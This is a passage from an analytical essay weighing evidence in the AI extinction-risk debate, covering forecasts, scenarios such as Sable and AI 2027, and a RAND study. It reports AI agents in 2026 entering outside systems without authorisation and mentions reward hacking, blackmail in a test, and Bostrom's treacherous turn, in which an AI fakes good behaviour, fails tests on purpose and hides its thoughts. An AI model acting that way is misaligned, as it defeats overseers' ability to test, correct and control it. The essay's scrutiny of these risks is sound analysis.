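Most of the Mechanize essay is about AIs' preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange ones, and they list six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including cheating on programming tasks, blackmail in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human vices. A LessWrong user called S.K. counters that some models have an unexplained fascination with spirals. Both sides can claim the evidence because nobody had said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human.

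Barnett and colleagues also give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of that, we assume she is being kind. They think we should treat helpful AIs the same way, since millions of people use them every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill anyone.

None of this bears on the capability premise, which is only about what a superintelligence could do if it tried. We can be sure that the colleague is kind and still ask whether she could get poison. Similarly, we can't learn from a chatbot's friendliness how much power a more intelligent system would have.

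Their demand for predictions about earlier systems does apply here. If greater cognitive ability brings much more power over opponents, we should see some sign of this as models improve, for example in computer security or negotiation. Their complaint about after-the-fact explanations also applies. If someone counts each new feat as a step towards takeover, and dismisses each disappointing trial because the model wasn't a superintelligence, then no result could count against the capability premise.

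An AI system's abilities are in one way easier to test than its motives. A system can pretend to be kinder than it is, or worse at mathematics, but it can't fake a proof of a theorem that is beyond its ability if somebody checks the proof. So although failures may not be reliable evidence of what a system can do, successes are fairly trustworthy as long as the answers weren't in the training data.

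### The replies

S.K. points out that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. Even a hostile model would therefore probably behave well today. This is a good answer to people who cite millions of harmless conversations as evidence of safety, because we would expect those conversations whether or not the models were hostile. But it also means that present behaviour can't support the pessimists either.

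Another reply is that evidence doesn't have to be empirical. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that if the nature of a future system logically implies certain risks, it is "silly" to respond that nobody has observed them. The same commenter complains that when researchers do produce the predicted behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as a toy. The first point is logically correct, and engineers rightly reject some bridge designs without building them. But they rely on measurements of the strength of steel. The capability premise similarly depends on how much power a given increase in intelligence brings, which can't be deduced from logic.

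Yudkowsky has also answered, as in his Kasparov example, that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is less than one in a billion billion. But we know this because physicists have measured the half-life on huge numbers of similar atoms, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences.

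### God's reasons and a machine's

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds the same problem in an old debate about God. Atheists argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. Yet a deer that dies slowly in a forest fire, with nobody there to see it, seems to suffer for nothing. Since much suffering seems pointless, atheists conclude that some of it probably is, and that such a God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists answer that human minds are too limited to draw this conclusion. God may have reasons that we can't conceive of, so the fact that suffering looks pointless isn't evidence that it is.

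Danaher sees the same move in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Critics had suggested that engineers keep an AI in a closed environment, test it many times and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI would behave well to get out, and would reveal its aims only once it was too strong for humans to stop. It might also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities, and disguise its thoughts if its creators monitored them.

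Danaher argues that taking the treacherous turn seriously leads to wider doubts, much as sceptical theism does. A sceptical theist who finds an injured child in the woods seems unable to tell whether he should help, because for all he knows the child's suffering serves some greater good. Similarly, if an AI can hide its intelligence, then Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, might already have become a superintelligence and been waiting to act.

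Danaher draws two possible conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. Either the idea of the treacherous turn is absurd and needs revising, because it makes us distrust the ordinary testing that has served engineers well, or it is correct and we should be far more worried than even Bostrom is. If it is correct, we should shut down all AI research and hope that none of our machines has already made the turn. Danaher also says the comparison with belief in God is weaker in two respects. Belief in God affects almost everything a believer thinks about the world, whereas the doubt about AI affects only what we infer about AIs. And if God made everything, everything we see is some evidence of his intentions, while tests in a closed environment show only a little of what a machine might do.

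The best answer is that a machine needs particular abilities to deceive its testers, and people can look for those abilities before they are fully developed. It has to recognise a test, work out which answer will get it released and stay consistent. Nobody had reason to think Watson could do any of this. Suppose a safe AI passes a test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous AI that can't recognise the test passes 30 per cent of the time. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the chance that the AI is safe from 50 to 77 per cent. If the dangerous AI can recognise the test and passes 98 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance only to just over 50 per cent.

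So good behaviour is evidence about a simple system, but it becomes weaker as systems get better at deception, and testers then need other kinds of evidence. A bank, for example, checks a cashier's honesty by counting the money in the till. Researchers can copy an AI, put the copies in different situations and study how they work inside. Theologians can't do this with God. The answer fails only if we assume that the machine would defeat every such check, including those designed while it was still weak. That assumption makes the machine's ability to deceive unlimited, and Danaher's comparison then fully applies.

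### Scoring the forecasts

Dated forecasts are a better guide than complaints about method. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about present facts and disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, which is why dated forecasts are needed. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Yampolskiy, who thinks a superintelligence would be impossible to control, agreed on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from failures.

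More facts about today's AI won't settle a dispute like that unless each side says what it expects to happen next. Some of the podcast guests do. LeCun predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block the attempt as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That forecast could turn out to be wrong. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers nearly always stated their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated, which makes it harder to tell which claims a failed forecast would refute.

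Here are four earlier predictions, with their results:

| Prediction | Who made it | Result | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology will soon wipe out humanity | Yudkowsky, around 2000 | Wrong | How fast a dangerous technology would arrive |
| His team could build an artificial general intelligence before 2010 | Yudkowsky, around 2000 | Wrong | How hard such a machine is to build |
| Programs that label photographs have no chance with simple questions about Frisbee | Brooks, 2017 | Right about those programs, but later ones succeed | Common sense in machines |
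| An AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky (at least 16 per cent) and Paul Christiano (8 per cent), 2021 | It happened | Speed of progress in mathematics |

The first two come from *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Garfinkel describes Yudkowsky's forecasting record as fairly mixed at best and thinks he tends to express dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples. They were about twenty years old when he listed them, and Yudkowsky had disowned them. They are still a good reason not to believe in doom merely because Yudkowsky does, and Garfinkel uses them only for that. They also fit a pattern in which Yudkowsky underestimated the work needed to turn an idea into a working machine. He had expected a small team to write a program that improved itself, but today's systems are built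 on neural networks that cost enormous sums to train.

Brooks was right about the photo-labelling programs of 2017, even though chatbots now answer his Frisbee questions. But the conclusion he drew from such failures has aged badly. He thought that research on general AI was mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as fifty years before, and he described the success of deep learning as an isolated event.

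Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast was better than that of Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that systems from OpenAI and Google both scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed that its model used only general-purpose techniques. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so anyone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's view of progress by two to one. But both had thought the result unlikely, and a medal in mathematics is evidence about cognitive ability, not about power.

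Forecasts can also overestimate AI. The specialists who predicted the results of the biology trial expected far more beginners to succeed with a model's help than actually did.

The prediction closest to the capability premise had no date. In 2007 Yudkowsky made fun of people who say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence, as if charisma came from the kidneys and not the brain. He meant that a machine could have charisma too. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI more persuasive than champion debaters in written conversation, which fits his view. But he had said only that such a machine was possible. Because an unpersuasive chatbot in 2015 would not have counted against that claim, the later result doesn't count as a successful test of it.

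### Agents in other people's computers

In 2026, AI agents accessed the systems of real organisations without authorisation. People who fear superintelligence had long warned that an AI might break out of the environment its developers put it in, and it is natural to see the incidents as confirming that warning.

An AI agent that oversteps its limits while pursuing a task supports the pessimists' view only to the extent that they thought such an event more likely than others did. The event also fits the view of Brooks, who wrote in 2017 that dangerous superintelligences would not take us by surprise, because less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before them. And it fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks already had precedents, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it. The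 pessimists may have warned in general terms about what a superintelligence would do, but such a warning doesn't imply any particular probability that a much weaker system will do something similar.

The incidents count against some of the stronger statements on each side. Andreessen described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", which is hard to reconcile with agents entering systems that nobody had authorised them to enter. Pinker's image of an impotent brain in a vat also looks less apt, since software can evidently reach machines its developers didn't mean it to use.

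Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI still too weak to kill us "can't escape onto the internet". Agents that get into outside systems but are nowhere near able to defeat humanity are a difficulty for them too, because they don't fit that description. These agents fall in the middle range that Barnett and colleagues expected, but that doesn't show that people will correct the problems they see there in time.

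The incidents are modest evidence for the capability premise. Breaking into computers is an early step in most takeover stories, and it is no longer hypothetical. The later steps, such as keeping control against governments and running power stations without human help, remain untested.

### What should lower confidence in the premise

A defender of the capability premise can escape the charge by saying now which results would make her less confident. These would be reasonable candidates:

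- **Attackers stop improving.** Researchers let each new model attack copies of real networks, defended by people who have the previous model's help. Over several generations, scores on programming tests keep rising but the attackers' success rate doesn't.
- **Resources beat skill.** In war games or business simulations, researchers give the AI side less to start with, as in handicap chess. Better models turn out to overcome no larger a disadvantage than their predecessors did.
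- **Accomplices are no easier to recruit.** Employees who have agreed to take part in security tests refuse improper requests from the newest models as often as they refuse them from human fraudsters.
- **Copies give each other away.** Many copies of a model receive a joint task that they must conceal, and as models improve, their overseers still discover the plan almost every time.
- **Somebody calculates a low ceiling.** Heninger showed that no intelligence could predict more than about 12 bounces in pinball. A similar result for a step that every takeover needs, with the limit close to human ability, would be worth more than any number of trials.

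A model might fail the trials on purpose, so researchers would have to train it hard to succeed and include models too simple to fake a failure. One result showing no improvement would prove little, because the next generation might do better. Several in a row should lower the confidence of anyone who had predicted a rise. The forecaster whose confidence fell to 20 per cent when hacking failed to improve would be at about 6 per cent after a second such result, if she gave it the same probabilities and treated the two results as independent.

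The same trials would provide the warning signs Andreessen asks for, since results should rise steeply in several of them at once as AI approaches the danger zone. A critic who asks for a testable hypothesis therefore has to say in advance how steep a rise would change his mind.

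## How specific must a risk argument be?

Trials can test one step of a takeover at a time, but people who ask how a superintelligence would win usually want the whole story. A claim such as "it would find a way" gives them nothing to check. Adding details makes a story easier to check but less likely to be true, because each detail could be wrong. If a takeover story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten such steps, the chance is about 11 per cent.

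People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that, in the coming year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. They asked another group how likely a break in relations was for any reason. The first group gave a higher probability, although the second possibility includes the first. Adding details to a takeover story can likewise make it more convincing while making it less probable.

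*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that most AI doomsday scenarios rely on compounding assumptions. That is a fair warning about any single scenario, but the 33 per cent is the chance of one scenario, not of a takeover by any route. The figure also depends on how many steps the scenario is divided into. If we split each of the five steps in two, each of the ten smaller steps must have a chance of about 89 per cent to give the same total. A critic who assigns 80 per cent to every step, however small, can make even a routine event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

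Refuting a story also doesn't refute the claim it illustrates. Suppose a forecaster thinks a takeover is 30 per cent likely, and one particular story accounts for one of those 30 percentage points. If a critic proves that this story can't happen, the forecaster should lower her estimate to 29 ÷ 99, or about 29.3 per cent. Finding an obstacle that also blocks the other stories would justify a much larger reduction.

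### Example, forecast or proof

What a refutation achieves also depends on why someone told the story.

| The story is offered as | What its teller claims | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An example | Something of this kind could happen | A flaw that all stories of this kind share |
| A forecast | Events will probably go roughly like this | Events that go differently |
| Proof that a route exists | Every step is possible | One impossible step |

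*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, is mainly a forecast, and they called it their best guess. It follows an invented company whose AIs gradually take over its research, and it has two endings. In one, people slow AI development and keep control. In the other, the AIs release engineered diseases in 2030, and drones kill survivors in places such as bunkers. titotal objected that the model behind the scenario's dates had too little support from either theory or data. That is a serious problem for a forecast, but the scenario could describe a possible route to catastrophe even if its dates are wrong.

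Three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describe an AI called Sable, mainly as an example. Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it where nobody is watching, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, argues that the story makes things too easy for Sable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as carelessly. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. The break-ins of 2026 support Kraus on this last point, because people did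 discover that AI agents were responsible.

These objections seriously weaken Sable as a forecast but weaken it less as an example, since Yudkowsky and Soares could tell another story with more alert humans in it. Kraus shows that Sable's route depends on particular lapses and treats each obstacle Sable gets past as a possible defence, which nobody could do with only the claim that a superintelligence would find a way. Developers could become suspicious when an AI starts to think in a language that nobody can interpret, or have cheap language models read its memories and emails for signs of a plot. Companies and laboratories could tighten their security.

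The factories are harder to assess. Kraus accepts that simulations and better use of existing data might speed up Sable's research enormously, but doubts that Sable could easily invent such factories, especially if it were only moderately smarter than people. To settle this, someone would have to estimate how much work the invention takes.

### Epoch AI's three steps

Epoch AI wants more people to make estimates of this kind, and in July 2026 it proposed a method:

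1. Choose one technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machines they can use to act on the world. One might assume, for example, that each can replace a person who works remotely, and needs a single H100 (a common AI chip) to run.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

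The method combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Exploratory engineering uses known science to work out whether a future technology is possible and what building it would take. Epoch AI thinks the usual alternatives are too indirect. Even if we knew that AI would multiply the world's economic output by a hundred, we couldn't infer whether it could make nanotechnology or a biological weapon. Similarly, fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but this is weak evidence about what AI could build.

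Epoch AI knows of only one public study that already works this way, by Damon Binder on energy. Binder studies a minimal solar power system, and his main assumption is an economy with abundant robot labour. He finds that the amount of solar power could double in a matter of weeks. This bears on a takeover because an AI that got rid of people would need a way to keep its electricity on without them.

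How long people have to notice and respond depends heavily on the doubling time. If an AI starts with one megawatt and doubles it every four weeks, it will have about 8,200 megawatts after a year, as much as eight large nuclear reactors produce. If doubling takes six months, it will have only four megawatts after a year and will need six and a half years to reach 8,200.

Binder's assumption about robots matters just as much. It is reasonable for an economy that already has robots, but a takeover might have to begin without them. If the number of robots doubles only every six months, and each can install a fixed number of panels a month, the power supply can't keep doubling every four weeks. Critics and defenders of Binder's result could therefore start by looking at how quickly robots can build robots.

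Some people object that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't foresee a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI responds by modelling something weaker, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. If these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, so what the expert-level AIs could do is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If they probably couldn't build it, the remaining dispute is about what extra intelligence would add.

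The lower bound holds only if the smarter AIs are as numerous and as fast as the expert-level ones. If each needed a thousand times as much computing power, the same hardware would run a million of them instead of a billion. If the expert-level AIs fail because each experiment takes a month and they need hundreds in a row, smarter AIs may also have to wait. But if they fail because they lack an idea, as biologists may have lacked the idea for CRISPR, smarter AIs might think of it.

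Epoch AI's method also leaves out opposition. Building a solar panel involves no opponent, but people would resist a takeover. To apply the method to the capability premise, we would have to add assumptions about what people would know, when they would find out and how they would respond.

### Three sceptics try to kill everyone

Vermeer's team at RAND consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical that AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that they also doubted whether forecasts putting a percentage on the risk were useful. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove this.

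The Sociable, a technology news site, describes the 2025 study as war-gaming. Vermeer says much of the work consisted of comparing physical quantities with what extinction would require.

| Route | What stands in the way | Did the team rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs | Very nearly |
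| Engineered disease | Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them | No |
| Climate manipulation | Carbon dioxide would leave the poles habitable, but much stronger gases would not | No |

The example of disease shows how hard it would be to cause extinction. Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 alive out of eight billion, an AI would have to kill all but one person in two million. Even a combination of diseases would miss people who had isolated themselves. In *AI 2027*, drones kill those survivors.

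The climate route requires a few hundred megatons of gas, which is less than the weight of the plastic people make each year. The gas would last for hundreds or thousands of years. But an AI would have to keep international monitors from noticing, and even if it spread the production of 300 megatons over ten years, factories would have to make about 82,000 tonnes a day.

The sceptics didn't get the result they expected. Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone one day, though it would be immensely hard and couldn't happen by accident. Compared with Sable's story, the study is more informative about whether enough gas or disease could kill everyone, but less informative about how an AI would get hold of either. Because the team chose three familiar threats, its results can't rule out a new one such as Sable's tiny factories.

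### When is a possibility enough?

Since nobody can examine every route, we need some standard for possibilities that remain open. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) proposes one for the debate about nanotechnology, in which critics feared that self-copying machines might replace humanity. It defines a mere possibility argument as one that moves directly from "this could lead to disaster" to "so we shouldn't do it".

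The mere possibility of disaster is sometimes a good reason not to do something. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. "It might be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even if nobody has any reason to think it is. But he loses nothing by putting the pistol down, whereas giving up a technology usually means giving up its benefits. The same argument could also be made against almost anything we do, since almost anything might start a quarrel that ends in a war.

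Hansson therefore offers two tests. One is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that helps prevent wars. The other is to ask whether the bad effect is just as plausible without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful invention might do the same, so this is no special reason to stop nanotechnology.

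"A superintelligence might kill us all" has some trouble with the first test, because a superintelligence might also save us from a plague that would otherwise kill us all. The two possibilities cancel out only if the rescue is at least as plausible as the disaster and we couldn't achieve the rescue without a superintelligence. The argument does better on the second test. People can start wars and spread diseases without AI, but no existing opponent can outthink all of humanity. Hansson also lists signs that an uncertain danger is serious, including novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. A superintelligence that overpowered humanity would show all three.

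Passing these tests justifies only a closer look at an argument. In one of Hansson's dialogues, a smoker hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that newspapers have said the same about eggs and milk. The answer is that about half of smokers die early because of smoking. Defenders of the capability premise have no such statistic, so they need to offer something else, such as a route whose steps others can inspect. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* argues similarly that in medical ethics, science combined with analysis of the argument can defeat appeals to mere possibility.

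### Risks that nobody can inspect

Thorstad (2023) wants a risk argument to show more than that a catastrophe is possible. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he examines the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. He finds that Ord supports it mostly with familiar facts about laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme and a murderous cult. Ord asks what will happen once members of such a cult are able to create a pandemic, and Thorstad responds that "questions are not arguments".

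A commenter replied that even if amateur biology were certain to be dangerous in 2085, nobody could have empirical support for that now, because 2085 hasn't happened. That is true of the disaster itself, but somebody could list the steps that amateurs can't manage today and measure how quickly each is becoming easier.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which people who expect a catastrophe put more and more of their confidence in the risks that are hardest to study. He says that when they examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, none looked likely to kill everyone. That left engineered diseases and AI, where there is much less evidence. The hosts suggest that this shift could be reasonable, because we can't dismiss a risk that we can't study. Thorstad agrees that if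 the total risk is high, it must come from such sources, but he sees no independent reason to think that it is high.

If we know that exactly one of ten closed boxes holds a bomb, and the first nine turn out to be empty, the bomb must be in the tenth. But suppose there is an even chance that nobody planted any bombs, and otherwise each box has an independent 10 per cent chance of holding one. The tenth box then starts with a 5 per cent chance of holding a bomb, which falls to about 2.8 per cent after we find the other nine empty.

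Thorstad's conclusion follows only if the risks are connected, as the boxes are by the possible bomber. The path of an asteroid is no evidence about a machine that can plan. Any connection would have to be through the people who warn about these risks. If they overestimated several dangers that we could check, we should trust them less about one that we can't.

Thorstad also told Pierson and Gibert that when he asks for a detailed argument that a pandemic could end humanity, people refuse because the details would be dangerous to publish. He asked one prominent effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no answer. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for causing a pandemic, but nobody can check the claim if no outsider sees the details. Software has the same problem, and researchers who find a security flaw often report it privately to the maker, then publish it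 once it is fixed.

Security engineers also put a stricter burden of proof than Thorstad does on anyone who claims a system is safe. Whoever wants to rely on a new cipher has to give grounds for trusting it, and it isn't enough that nobody has described a way to break it. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to computer security because the defences must withstand every odd case that an intelligent adversary might exploit. The case of KataGo supports this caution, since its developers had no idea that amateurs could beat it until researchers went looking for a weakness.

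But engineers also write down a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, abilities and resources. No defence is secure against an attacker without limits, so an engineer who assumed no limits could never approve anything. Like Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, the engineers' caution is a rule for designers, not evidence that the machine would win.

### A research grant and a ban

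How specific a risk argument must be depends partly on what its defender wants people to do. MIRI, the institute that Soares heads, regards extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development, and its research leaders put the chance at "upward of 90%". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until people could develop superintelligence without these risks, but leave current, safe applications available.

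It seems obvious that such a ban needs far stronger evidence than a research grant does. On a simple calculation of costs and benefits, though, an action is worthwhile if:

risk × share of the risk it removes × harm > cost

Suppose we value the harm at a million units. A grant that costs 1 unit and removes a ten-thousandth of the risk breaks even if the probability of harm is 1 per cent. A ban that costs 10,000 units and halves the risk breaks even at 2 per cent. With these invented figures, the ban costs ten thousand times as much as the grant but needs only twice the probability to break even, because it removes 5,000 times as much of the risk.

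The ban still needs more justification than the grant, because we may be badly wrong about the risk. If there is no risk, the grant will have wasted 1 unit and the ban 10,000, and much of the ban's losses will fall on people who never agreed to it. The grant might also pay for a study like Epoch AI's, which would help us decide whether to have a ban. Someone who wants an immediate ban must therefore explain why it can't wait for the results. One good reason, if she can support it, is that the machine may arrive first.

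She can't avoid the need for evidence by claiming a larger harm. If the harm is large enough, the ban breaks even at any probability above zero, and she is again arguing from a mere possibility. The same reasoning would support a ban on anything else that someone said might end the world.

MIRI's figure of more than 90 per cent also needs a different kind of support from a figure of 2 per cent. One complete route whose every step can be checked would show that a takeover is possible, but not that it is that likely, because any one detailed story is improbable. To support its figure, MIRI needs a general reason why people's defences would fail on nearly every route, such as evidence that attackers improve much faster than defenders as AI advances. Vermeer, who did not rule out two routes to extinction, still opposes a shutdown because he thinks the catastrophe too uncertain to justify giving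 up AI's benefits. He prefers steps that would help whatever the risk from AI, such as cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases.

Sceptics need to give details too, because "we would switch it off" is as vague as "it would find a way". Somebody has to notice the danger, persuade the people in charge, get them to act in time, find every copy and shut them all down. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the plan has about a 33 per cent chance of working, though people might have other plans. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND suggests asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. A sceptic who answers "a million" has accepted that there is some way for an AI to kill that many, and can then explain what would stop it from killing more.
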